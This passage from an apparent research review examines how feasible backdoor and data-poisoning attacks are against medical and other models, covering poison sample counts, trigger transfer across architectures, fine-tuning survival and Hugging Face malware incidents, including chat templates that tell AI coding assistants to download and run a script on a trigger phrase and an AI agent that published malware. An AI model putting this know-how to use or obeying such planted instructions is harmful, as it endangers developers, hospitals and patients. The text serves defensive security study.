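Chang and colleagues surveyed 106 healthcare practitioners in the United States about threats, asking them to rate how feasible it would be for different people to see, insert or alter training data. The survey did not ask what share of training data was public. Most participants used or managed AI at work instead of building it. About a quarter were nurses, 15% were pharmacists, 12% were doctors, and one was an IT administrator.

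| Possible attacker | Average rating: access to training data | Average rating: direct access to the model's weights or architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminal | 5.14 | 4.94 |
| Cloud provider of machine learning | 4.92 | 4.69 |
| Healthcare practitioner | 4.78 | 3.25 |
| Healthcare organisation | 4.16 | 3.59 |
| Healthcare researcher | 4.10 | 3.75 |
| Rival company | 3.56 | 3.52 |
| Patient | 2.19 | 1.96 |

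(Higher ratings mean that participants thought it more feasible.)

The participants rated healthcare researchers below cybercriminals, cloud providers and their own colleagues for access to training data. Chang and colleagues argue that researchers who assemble datasets and design foundation models (large pretrained models that others adapt) may be in the best position to compromise a model, because many others build on their work. These views are compatible, because a nurse has some idea of who can open the hospital's records but little reason to know who assembled a public dataset or pretrained the model behind a diagnostic tool. The ratings are therefore better evidence about insiders than about the supply chain.

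The survey also gives reason to doubt the hospital example. Participants mostly saw AI in features of electronic health records (64.2%) and in administrative work (47.2%), and relatively few saw it in medical imaging. Yet image diagnosis accounts for about 36% of the research on the security and privacy of healthcare AI. The typical medical model these practitioners see may process notes and records, which may be harder to publish than X-rays because the text itself can identify the patient. The case for the public-data attacker is therefore probably stronger for medical images than for medical AI as a whole.

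### The claim that 100 to 500 examples are enough

If an attack needs only a few hundred altered examples, even a developer who uses little public data is exposed. Abtahi and colleagues argue that this is true of healthcare AI, which attackers can compromise with as few as 100 to 500 poisoned samples, typically with success rates of at least 60%. They say that success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data.

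They ran no new attack. They combined the results of 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. Their summary of the earlier results includes these:

| Type of model | Poisoned examples | Success rate | Size of training set | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image networks | 100–500 | 70–95% | 10,000–1 million images | Laboratory tests on versions of CIFAR and ImageNet and some medical images |
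| Vision transformers | 200–400 | 65–85% | 100,000–1 million images | Standard image benchmarks |
| Large language models | 250–500 | 60–80% | 1–100 million tokens (pieces of text) | Standard language datasets |
| Language models tuned with human feedback | 100–250 | 60–75% | 1,000–100,000 examples | Artificial feedback in controlled tests |
| Language models trained jointly by several parties | 250 | at least 60% | 10,000 examples per party | Simulated parties, one of them malicious |

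Abtahi and colleagues list medical uses for these models, such as radiology and clinical notes, but most of the results come from everyday photographs and general text. The phrase "healthcare AI systems" is therefore broader than the experiments support. The results are still relevant because medical image classifiers use the same kinds of network, but nobody in these tests attacked a system that a hospital was using.

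Other studies fall below and above the range. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 photographs, while Hong and colleagues found that poisoning needed at least 1,000 to match their handcrafted attack. The method can matter more than the number. For example, Ma and colleagues' simple patch worked on CIFAR-10 only if they also changed the labels.

Abtahi and colleagues explain the small numbers by repetition. A developer usually passes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images expose the model to the trigger 750 to 1,250 times, which they consider enough regardless of the amount of clean data. This explanation is incomplete because the clean images are repeated too, so the ratio stays the same. A better explanation might be that clean images never contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to ignore it, and adding more of them needn't weaken the backdoor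 much. This is consistent with the finding that backdoor success in large language models depended on the number of poisoned documents. Abtahi and colleagues also cite evidence that image networks need about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether they are trained on 10,000 images or 1 million.

If that holds for chest X-rays, the hospital's attacker could succeed by altering 250 of the 80,000 public images, or about 0.3%. But Abtahi and colleagues mostly consider a different attacker, an insider such as a radiology technician who adds altered images to the private data during ordinary work. An attacker might need to alter more images if they come from other hospitals.

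In one of the eight scenarios, outsiders add to the private data without ever seeing it. They attend appointments with invented medical histories, which software writes into the health records on which the hospital later trains its models. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would take 200 to 500 people and cost $20,000 to $200,000. They know of no precedent and have low confidence in the scenario.

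In their supply-chain scenario, an attacker poisons a medical foundation model before hospitals fine-tune it. The scenario assumes 1,000 to 2,000 altered examples, well above the headline range. They rate their confidence in it as medium, meaning that similar studies in related fields support it. Of the eight scenarios, they rate five as medium and three as low. A high rating would require direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

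### What attackers have put into the supply chain

We can't infer how often attackers tamper with models from how many developers mix public and private data, because attackers might ignore those developers or target others who use no private data. The main evidence on how often attacks happen is a record of incidents, most of them on Hugging Face, the website where many developers share models and datasets.

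Most of these incidents involve ordinary malicious software. Some model files can run code when loaded, so an attacker can use one to deliver a program that steals passwords or takes over the computer. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) distinguishes these attacks on the computer from backdoors, which compromise the model's behaviour. Both can spread through the same websites, and a single file could contain both.

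Several groups have searched Hugging Face for malicious files. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a scanner that ran for more than three months on a copy of the site at Ant Group, a financial technology company. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites a much broader count by the security company Protect AI. Düzgün (2026) describes the newest search in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

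| Search | What it covered | What it found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | More than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts | 1 model in 7,700 |
| Protect AI, up to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models | 1 model for every 27 repositories |
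| Düzgün, November 2026 | All 3,273,389 public model repositories | 5 malicious models | 1 repository in 655,000 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 20,000, mainly because the searches counted different things. An "unsafe or suspicious" issue is a warning and need not involve an attacker, whereas Düzgün counted models that carried an actual attack. The searches also took place at different times, and a website can remove malicious models in between. None of the rates is an estimate of how many models contain a backdoor.

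People had downloaded Düzgün's five models 2,428 times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of the models had a program for controlling Windows computers attached to the end of the model file. Their publisher later changed the chat template, a short script that formats each prompt, so that the model would give users a command that started the program. Copies downloaded before that change contained the program but nothing to start it, so there were fewer victims than downloads.

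The other three models are the closest thing in this record to a real backdoor. Their chat templates contain an instruction for AI coding assistants to download and run a script when a user's message includes a certain common phrase, which works much like a trigger. Because the instruction is in the template and not in anything the model learned, a developer could find it by reading the template and remove it without retraining. Planting it also required no knowledge of anyone's training data.

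Attackers have also reached the supply chain through software. Smith and Ingram describe how someone uploaded a malicious package in late 2022 with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Some users' computers installed it in place of the real one, and it collected user names, system details and personal files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists this incident along with flaws in a Hugging Face library and attacks on the automated systems that build software. An attacker with that kind of access could in principle change the training code, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov imagined, but the PyTorch package stole information instead.

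AI agents now carry out some of these attacks. In November 2026, an agent published a fake language model containing a program that stole passwords and keys, then ran the program on its own machine and leaked its own keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). One of the fake models contained no weights. In July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had been the target of a cyberattack powered by an AI agent, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This one was different from anything we had handled before*. An attacker who could change files on a site like Hugging Face could alter a model that people already use, without having to persuade anyone to trust a new one.

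None of these incidents is known to have involved a backdoor that an attacker trained into a model or wrote into its weights. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE says that tampering with a model's behaviour has already happened "in the wild". Its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which a model that spread false information was made to look like the original on a public website. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real cases of data poisoning, but poisoning includes cruder sabotage, so those reports don't establish that anyone planted a backdoor.

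The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. A search for malicious code will not find a backdoor that consists of ordinary-looking weights. The victim might not notice one either, because its effects are harder to recognise as a crime than the use of a stolen password. If a small bright mark made the hospital group's classifier label a few diseased chests "normal" each year, the group would probably treat them as ordinary mistakes.

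Attackers might also prefer malware because a program that steals passwords works on almost any computer and can make money at once, whereas a backdoor in an X-ray classifier is useful only if a hospital adopts the model and someone later presents the trigger. Chang and colleagues cite a US medical fraud case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. Deceiving insurers can be lucrative, but it is easier to bill for treatment that never took place, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

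## Whether missing the private data weakens the attack

Suppose an attacker does target a developer who mixes public and private data, but has never seen the private part. To find out how much this hurts the attack, researchers have to keep the attacker's access fixed, say as the supplier of a pretrained model, and change only the data S that the attacker holds. Write A(S) for the attack success rate on the developer's own population P when the attacker designs the attack with S. The cost of missing the private part is then

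A(D_pub ∪ D_priv) − A(D_pub).

An attacker's data can be inadequate because there is too little of it or because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between two sets of data. Distribution shift is the main concern for the hospital's attacker.

Researchers rarely compare attacks with and without the private data, because they usually hide the model from the attacker rather than the data. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), a typical example, the attacker has the whole released training set but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training procedure. A few other studies vary the attacker's data, but none makes the full comparison.

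### Tampered models and substitute photographs

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) studied knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model downloaded from a public site. The attacker supplies the teacher. The developer trains the student only on clean images, so the backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs on those images.

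Wang and Zhao split the CIFAR-10 training images into two equal halves, one for the attacker and one for the developer. Across nine combinations of three student architectures and three distillation methods, the attack success rate was above 89% in eight and 60.8% in the other. In the same tests on ImageNet-50, the rate ranged from 69.7% to 98.5%. So an attacker can succeed without any of the developer's images, if both have images from the same population. These tests don't show how much the missing half weakened the attack, because the attacker didn't have that half in any of them.

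In a further test, the attacker still used CIFAR-10, but the developer used CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. The attack succeeded slightly more often than before (99.6% against 98.5% with one distillation method). However, the teacher's clean accuracy was only 64.6% on CINIC-10, compared with about 87% on CIFAR-10, and the students' accuracy fell too. The backdoor may not have caused these drops, since a clean teacher trained on CIFAR-10 would probably also do poorly on the new images. Even so, a developer who tested such a student might reject it, and then the backdoor would be useless. The shift in data was also only partial, because CINIC-10 includes CIFAR-10 images.

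Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, tested a case where the attacker's and developer's datasets differed more clearly. Their attacker supplies a pretrained model to developers with little expertise, such as medical research institutes. The developer adapts the model to a new task without changing it, by learning a "visual prompt", a border of pixels around every image. The trigger is a white square in the corner. In the main tests, the attacker and the developer each had half of the same dataset. In the distribution-shift test, the developer used CIFAR-10 and the attacker used STL-10, a different collection of photographs with nearly the same classes.

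When the attacker wanted the model to assign every triggered image to one class, changing the dataset hardly mattered. The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with STL-10, while 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images were enough for 98.6%. An untampered model assigned 17.0% of images with the white square to that class.

An attacker who only wanted wrong answers lost much more. The share of triggered images that the model misclassified fell from 92.4% to 74.7%. The real loss is larger, because the model prepared with STL-10 misclassified 53.4% of images even without the trigger. The trigger therefore added only about 21 points. In a matched test on a larger network, the trigger raised the error rate from 8.1% to 94.9%.

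The likely reason is the rule the model had to learn. In the first attack, every triggered image gets the same answer. In the second, the attacker trained the model to give each triggered image the label that follows its correct one in the list of classes. To do that, the model must first recognise the image, and it recognised the developer's images poorly. The insurance applicant's case is easier because, as in the first attack, the wanted answer is always the same, "normal".

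The tampered model also lost its accuracy advantage when the attacker used STL-10 instead of matched data. With matched data, tampering had raised the larger network's clean accuracy on the developer's task from 51.6% to 91.0%, because the attacker had in effect trained it on similar images. With STL-10, the tampered model scored 54.2%, against 54.1% for an untampered one, so a developer choosing between models on accuracy had no particular reason to pick it.

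Yang and colleagues also tried unrelated data, photographs of faces labelled by gender. The attack success rate was still 79.3%, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. A model this inaccurate may put many images in the target class with or without a trigger, so the 79.3% is weak evidence of a working backdoor.

### Two attacks on the same victims

The clearest evidence that the loss depends on the attacker's method comes from models that process computer code. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied data poisoning rather than tampering. (This is a different team from the Chang and colleagues who surveyed healthcare practitioners.) The victim trains a model to suggest a name for a piece of code, and the triggers are altered variable names. The attacker chooses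 these variable names using a surrogate model trained on a different dataset from the victim's.

They compared two attacks. The older one takes variables one at a time and searches for names that exploit the surrogate's weaknesses. The newer one looks for names that would still work if the surrogate's weights were slightly different, on the theory that such names exploit something common to all code rather than the quirks of one dataset. The table shows the attack success rates against one of their two victim models, with the older attack first.

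| Attacker's dataset | Victim trains on Py150 | Victim trains on CodeSearchNet | Victim trains on PyTorrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 76.5% / 77.2% | 86.2% / 94.4% | 72.3% / 79.0% |
| CodeSearchNet | 65.6% / 76.9% | 94.6% / 94.8% | 76.4% / 79.5% |
| PyTorrent | 63.3% / 76.6% | 91.3% / 94.5% | 79.5% / 79.8% |

When the attacker and the victim used the same dataset, the two attacks did about equally well, averaging 83.5% for the older attack and 83.9% for the newer one. Using different datasets lowered the older attack's average by 7.7 points, to 75.9%, and the newer one's by 0.5, to 83.5%. If researchers had tested only the older attack, they might have concluded that using data the attacker hasn't seen gives a victim real protection.

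All three datasets consist of Python code and two of them come from GitHub, so they may be more alike than X-rays from two hospitals. Chang and colleagues also note that the simplest triggers, fixed snippets of code that never run, transfer well from one dataset to another, but a detector designed for code caught nearly all of them. The attacker therefore needed the right data largely to stay hidden.

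### Attacks that leave the model alone

Two more studies vary the attacker's data in smaller steps. In both, the attacker searches for input patterns that fool a clean model and alters neither the model nor its training data, so neither study involves a backdoor as defined here. They are still relevant to designing a trigger on substitute data, which is one part of a backdoor attack.

Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, attacked models that interpret data from phone motion sensors. They used three datasets. MotionSense and UCI record activities such as walking and sitting, and the third records people's gait, which a system can use to verify who they are. The attacker can query the model while training a generator that makes a separate small change to each recording. On the two activity datasets, 2% of the model's own training data was enough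 for the attack to work, but gait needed considerably more. Chathoth and Lee think this is because people walk so differently from one another.

They then gave the attacker only recordings that the model had not trained on. This table lists the success rate and the average size of the change to each sensor reading.

| Dataset | Attacker uses 70% of the model's training data | Attacker uses separate data, 70% of the total | Attacker uses separate data, 10% of the total |
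|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 91%, 0.22 | 81%, 0.39 | 54%, 0.52 |
| MotionSense | 98%, 0.08 | 98%, 0.53 | 95%, 0.77 |
| UCI | 97%, 0.09 | 98%, 0.56 | 96%, 0.74 |

On the activity datasets, missing the private data made the attack more visible. The changes became six to ten times larger with separate data, although the success rates suggest that it is as good as the model's own. On UCI, random noise with an average size of 0.5 fooled the model 67% of the time, so some of the attack's 96% success rate comes from disturbance alone.

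For the gait results, Chathoth and Lee kept 20% of the data for testing and divided the rest between the attacker and the model. As the attacker's share grew from 10% to 70%, the model's shrank from 70% to 10%, so the rise from 54% to 81% could be due to the attacker having more data, the model having less, or both.

An earlier study, *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers looked for patterns that any model trained on a given dataset would associate with a class. They divided the CIFAR training images into ten parts and gave the attacker and the victim different selections. When each had half of the images, with none in common, the attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% on CIFAR-100.

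Across all the selections, the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and from 39% to 99% on CIFAR-100. The low rates don't correspond to how much data the attacker was missing. Against a CIFAR-100 victim that had the first half of the images, an attacker with the last 50% succeeded 75.8% of the time, but one with the last 60%, which includes all the same images, succeeded only 51.3% of the time. Something else must have caused much of the variation, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

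Ge and colleagues also simulated a distribution shift by giving the two sides different proportions of each CIFAR-10 class. The average success rate over 18 models fell from 98.7% to 95.4%. All the images still came from one collection, so the test resembles attacking a hospital that sees more pneumonia rather than one with a different scanner. In their hardest test, the attacker had images from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about a tenth of the data. They reported a success rate of 70.3%, counting an attack as successful if the target class was among the model's five best guesses. If only the best guess counts, as in the definition used here, their results average about 43%.

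### A proof that one example can be enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some models even if the attacker has never seen the rest of the training data. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed the attacker knew all the data or its exact distribution.

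The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if this score is zero or more. The attacker picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and adds one training example of length r in that direction, x_p = r u, labeled "yes". In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every training example. The clean data therefore has little effect on the weights along u, and a single long example can determine them.

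Let n be the number of clean examples, R the length of the longest, and C the weight that training gives to errors. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between u and any clean example, ignoring its sign, so that τ is close to zero when they are nearly at right angles. Suppose that after training the classifier scored x_p below 1. The training method counts any such score as an error, so x_p would be contributing fully to the weights, and its score would be at least

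C (r² − n τ R r).

The first term is the contribution of x_p, and the second is the most that the clean examples together could subtract. If r is large enough to make this expression greater than 1, the assumption leads to a contradiction, so the classifier must give x_p a score of at least 1. The attacker can then turn any input into a "yes" by adding a large enough multiple of x_p.

The attacker doesn't need the training examples for this, but must know R, n, the architecture, the learning algorithm (including C) and the range of the model's outputs. For networks with several layers, they must also know how quickly the output changes near x_p. Not knowing the size of the private part is a minor problem for the attack on a linear classifier, because overestimating n only makes r larger than necessary. Not knowing the architecture or the algorithm is more serious, because each proof applies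 to a particular kind of model and training.

The public X-rays could help the attacker in one special case. If the clean data is always zero in some direction, for example at a pixel that is always black, an attacker who knows this needs only r > 1/√C, however large n is. The best linear classifier then treats clean inputs exactly as it would have without the poisoned example. The attacker could look for such a pixel in the 80,000 public images. But if the hospital group's own scanner prints a letter over that pixel, the private images are not all zero there and the guarantee no longer holds.

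The general guarantee requires a condition that ordinary images cannot meet. With 100,000 greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, chance alone makes τ about 0.02, so r has to be about 2,000 times R. Peinemann and colleagues found that much less was enough in practice. When they trained networks to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, and the trigger worked on every test image. But the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. At that length, the triggered inputs would almost certainly fall outside the range of pixel values that an image file can hold, and a metal marker on a patient's chest could not produce them.

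The proof for networks covers ReLU networks with very wide layers, whose weights stay near their random starting values during training. The networks must also have no biases, which are constants that most networks add at each unit. Without biases, doubling an input doubles the output, so the attacker can enlarge the trigger until it outweighs everything else in the image. The theorem doesn't apply to large image classifiers, because they generally have biases or similar components and training moves their weights a long way. Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a developer would notice the poisoned example.

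### Why the results diverge

The type of trigger explains much of the disagreement. An attacker can design a white square without any data, and a model can learn to respond to it whatever else the image contains. The fixed snippets of code have the same advantage. A subtle trigger usually exploits features that the surrogate learned from the attacker's data, so it weakens if the victim's model has learned different features, as happened to the older attack on code models. Attacks that keep the labels correct are also the most vulnerable to the entanglement that Li, Sun and colleagues describe.

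Distillation is an exception to the pattern that more conspicuous triggers work better. When Wang and Zhao replaced their faint trigger with a plain white patch, the attack success rate in one kind of student fell from 97–99% to 75–91%. On ImageNet-50, doubling the optimised trigger's maximum strength reduced success from 72.6% to 42.8% with one distillation method, but doubling it again raised success to 67.4%.

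Wang and Zhao explain that the student is never trained on images containing the trigger, so it can inherit the backdoor only if the backdoor slightly distorts the teacher's outputs on ordinary images. If the teacher has learned the trigger separately from the rest of the image, those outputs contain little trace of it. A trigger that is independent of image content may therefore be less likely to survive distillation, even though it should be more robust to changes in the data. How much the missing data weakens the attack thus also depends on what the developer does with the supplied model.

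### Why hospitals are a different case

None of these experiments used medical images. Eggen and colleagues did use them, but the attacker's images came from the same collections as the client's. The photographs in CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CINIC-10 are a poor guide to what happens when the attacker's and client's images come from different hospitals. A dog takes up much of a photograph and has the same label in every collection. A sign of disease may take up a tiny part of an X-ray, while the scanner, exposure and image processing affect the whole image. Radiologists at two hospitals may also disagree about which X-rays are normal.

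An X-ray's style can also be a clue to the diagnosis. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so images that look as if they came from a portable machine are more likely to show serious disease. A classifier can learn that association, and a backdoor could become entangled with it. Learning where a picture came from helps a model much less with photographs of cars and dogs.

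The hospital's attacker may do no worse than the attackers in these studies, because in other respects chest X-rays are more alike than photographs. They show the same organs in shades of grey from much the same angle, and a small bright mark would look similar in all of them. But many X-rays already carry bright letters that show left and right. If the private images of diseased chests include marks that resemble the trigger, training on them would teach the classifier to disregard such marks, and the attacker could not have known that those images included them.

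A direct test would need chest X-rays from perhaps five hospitals, with no patient in more than one set. One hospital would stand in for the hospital group and supply the private images, and the others would supply the public ones. The experimenters would fix the attacker's access, the kind of trigger, the architecture and the training settings, and vary only the data available for designing the attack.

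| Data the attacker may use | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The public part and the private part | Shows what an attacker with all the data can achieve |
| The public part and as many extra images from the public hospitals | Shows whether private images help because of where they come from or only because there are more of them |
| The public part | Represents the public-data attacker |
| Images from one public hospital | Shows whether a variety of hospitals helps |
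| No X-rays | Represents the data-free attacker |

For a poisoning attack, the experiment would have to let every attacker, even one who has seen the private data, alter the same number of public images and no private ones. Otherwise the results would combine the effect of what attackers can see with the effect of what they can change, as they do in Li, Sun and colleagues' one-class tests.

The experimenters should measure success only on diseased patients from the private hospital, and report how often an honestly trained model classifies the same marked images as "normal". They should also compare the backdoored model's clean accuracy with the honest model's, because in Wang and Zhao's test with CINIC-10 the shift hurt accuracy but not the backdoor. They should run the experiment with each hospital in turn as the private one. Repeating it with the patients of all five hospitals shuffled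 together would separate the effect of a different hospital from the effect of images the attacker hasn't seen.

The experiment would need many training runs. In Choudhary and colleagues' work on traffic signs, success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points between runs. If X-ray results varied as much, measuring the difference between two kinds of attacker to within 10 points either way would take about 50 runs for each kind.

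## Whether unknown architecture and training settings weaken the attack

The public-data attacker lacks the private data and also doesn't know the victim's architecture a or training settings h. The victim's network may not respond to the trigger as the attacker's surrogate did, and the victim's training may erase an existing backdoor. A poisoner faces both problems, but the supplier of a pretrained model mainly faces the second because they know most of the architecture.

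### How a trigger transfers between architectures

Networks with different architectures often learn similar features (internal representations of an image) when they train on similar images, because the same edges, textures and shapes help to tell the classes apart. A pattern that moves an X-ray's features towards "normal" in the attacker's surrogate may therefore do the same in the hospital group's network, which researchers call transfer.

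A poisoning attacker may not need to know the victim's architecture, because the victim's model learns the trigger when it trains on the altered data. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, give an example with tables of records, such as bank customers' details. They designed a trigger on a neural network called TabNet and used it to poison XGBoost, a very different kind of model that combines many decision trees. With 1% of the training records altered, the attack success rate was between about 94% and 100%.

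A trigger made of random values did just as well against XGBoost as the optimised trigger, so the optimised trigger's success isn't good evidence of transfer. With 2% of the records altered, the random trigger succeeded 99.98% of the time on census data and 99.7% on bank marketing data, compared with 99.5% and 97.3% for the optimised one. XGBoost had evidently learned both triggers from the altered records. Tajalli and colleagues also report that their attack worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial service for training models automatically, so an attacker can succeed without choosing the architecture or the settings. However, their attacker had the whole training set, not just the public part.

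### Moving a backdoor between medical models

Transfer matters much more when the victim never trains on the trigger. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAPLe++* with medical foundation models that, like CLIP, match images to text. A hospital can adapt such a model without changing its weights by learning a "prompt", a short list of numbers that goes in front of each class name. The attacker learns a prompt together with a faint noise pattern, adds a small patch to the image, and publishes the prompt.

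The models were MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP for chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet for microscope images of tissue. The backdoor nearly always worked on the model the attacker had made it for.

| Model | Images | Attack success rate on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Chest X-rays (COVID, RSNA18, MIMIC) | 99.6%, 99.5%, 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP | Chest X-rays (COVID, RSNA18, MIMIC) | 100%, 99.9%, 99.6% |
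| PLIP | Tissue (Kather, PanNuke, DigestPath) | 98.2%, 96.4%, 96.8% |
| QuiltNet | Tissue (Kather, PanNuke, DigestPath) | 95.5%, 90.5%, 82.0% |

Khan and colleagues then moved each prompt and its noise pattern, unchanged, to the other model for the same kind of image. They measured

loss in transfer = success of an attack made for the new model − success of the attack moved to it.

The backdoor lost less than 10 points when transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, but became considerably weaker in the other direction. Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet depended little on the direction and more on the dataset. It was worst on Kather, which shows colorectal cancer tissue, and best on DigestPath, where the loss was close to zero.

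The difference between the two X-ray models may have more to do with the model that receives the prompt than with the prompt, because BioMedCLIP seems easier to backdoor by any method. When the attacker used only a simple *BadNets* patch during prompt learning, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on BioMedCLIP but 28% to 51% on MedCLIP.

A prompt made for a different model can also lower accuracy on clean images. On DigestPath, the backdoor kept its strength but clean accuracy fell substantially, so a hospital that tested the prompt would probably reject it. Some of the backdoor's apparent success could be ordinary misclassification, because there is no figure for how often the transferred prompt puts unmarked images in the target class.

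These tests of transfer are the most relevant to the hospital group's attacker because they use chest X-rays. But all four models match images to text in a similar way, and a learned prompt can transfer only between models whose text encoders accept it. The group's classifier might not use prompts at all.

### Comparing attackers with different knowledge

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared data-poisoning attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Their trigger gives every image it is added to nearly the same features, in a region between the classes where few ordinary images lie. A few altered training examples can then decide which class the network assigns to that region. In the main tests, the attacker altered 0.01% of the training images, which for CIFAR-10 is 5 out of 50,000.

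One attacker knew the architecture and had data from the victim's distribution. A second had similar data but a different architecture. The third, by the paper's definition, knew neither and relied on public substitutes. Averaged over three datasets and three networks of each kind, their success rates were:

| Victim's network | Labels of altered images | Knows data and architecture | Knows data only | Knows neither |
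|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Changed | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Convolutional | Correct | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Transformer | Changed | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Transformer | Correct | 98.5% | 93.4% | 91.7% |

Not knowing the architecture or the data didn't lower the attack's success rate against convolutional networks. Against transformers, not knowing the architecture lowered it by 4 or 5 percentage points, and not knowing the data lowered it by another 1 or 2. The less informed attackers had designed their triggers for the transformers on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, which processes images differently from a transformer. Even so, the lowest success rate for any attacker was 87.4%.

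The result for the third attacker is harder to interpret. The main text describes those tests by their mismatched architectures and doesn't specify the substitute data, so the last column is weak evidence about distribution shift. The results also lack the trigger's success rate on clean models. That rate matters because a clean network must also assign a tight cluster of triggered images to some class, which might sometimes be the target class.

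On TinyImageNet, the convolutional networks lost between 3.4 and 7.6 points of clean accuracy even when the attacker knew the data and the architecture. About ten altered images in 100,000 would be unlikely to cause such a large drop, so something else about the training may have differed.

### When data, architecture and training are all unknown

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, studies an attacker who knows none of the three. This attacker has only a surrogate model and surrogate data, both separate from the victim's, and can alter a small share of the victim's training examples. The attacker poisons these examples with one trigger and later uses variants of it that the victim has never seen.

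The tests covered five image datasets and five networks: two ResNets, a VGG and two vision transformers. When the attacker altered 0.5% of the training images, the original trigger succeeded at least 93.6% of the time and the unseen variants at least 90.0% on average. Clean accuracy fell by up to 3.4 points. With 1% altered, the original trigger's success rate averaged about 99% on the convolutional networks and 97% on the transformers. The tests did not include an attacker who knew the architecture and training settings, so they show that the attack can succeed without that knowledge but not how much the knowledge would help.

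Their theory explains what has to carry over from the surrogate. Take the average features of images with the original trigger, and let γ be the target class's lead over its nearest rival at that point. Let ρ be the distance within which most triggered images lie, and L the fastest rate at which any class score can change with distance. Over the distance ρ, the target's score can fall by at most Lρ and a rival's can rise by at most Lρ. The target class therefore still wins if 2Lρ is less than γ, or equivalently if

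q = 2Lρ / γ < 1.

The attacker can only try to make q small in the surrogate. To draw a conclusion about the victim, Feng, Su and colleagues assume that

q(victim) ≤ q(surrogate) + κ,

where κ limits how much worse the trigger can do in the victim's model. If q is 0.6 in the surrogate and κ is 0.3, the attack works. If κ is 0.5, the guarantee is gone, although the attack might still succeed. But κ depends on the victim's data, architecture and training, the very things this attacker doesn't know. The paper accordingly calls the assumption an abstraction "rather than a universal guarantee".

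The surrogate data is also described only as "disjoint" from the victim's, which could mean different images from similar sources. The threat model leaves the victim's training method open, but the main results vary the dataset, the network and the amount of poison, not the training schedule.

### What fine-tuning does to a backdoor

An attacker who supplies a pretrained model has to plan for the developer's further training, because whether the backdoor survives depends on which layers the developer updates, for how long, and on what data.

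The simplest case is a developer who freezes everything except the last layer. Write φ(x) for the features of image x and w for the last layer's weights for the target class, so that the class's score is w · φ(x). Suppose the trigger adds a fixed list of numbers d to the features. It then raises the target's score by w · d. One step of fine-tuning on clean images, with learning rate η, changes that boost by

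−η × Σ eᵢ (φ(xᵢ) · d),

where eᵢ is positive if the target's score on image xᵢ is too high and negative if it is too low.

If ordinary images have no features in the direction d, every φ(xᵢ) · d is zero and the boost stays the same however long the fine-tuning lasts. Training settings can still matter, because many recipes use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. If each step shrinks them by 0.001%, about 90% of the boost remains after 10,000 steps.

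Developers often replace the last layer because their classes differ from the original ones. The new weights have no connection to d, and clean fine-tuning will not create one if d is unrelated to ordinary images. The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a trigger whose features resemble those of a class the developer is likely to use. As the new layer learns that class, it also learns to respond to the trigger.

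### Backdoors that survive a new last layer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor on this idea in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*. (This is not the Wang team that studied trigger-free backdoors.) The attacker publishes a pretrained image model without access to the victim's data or fine-tuning. For each target class, the attacker downloads ten pictures from the internet, then makes the model's features for triggered images resemble its features for those pictures. The attacker also uses 50,000 unlabelled photographs from ImageNet.

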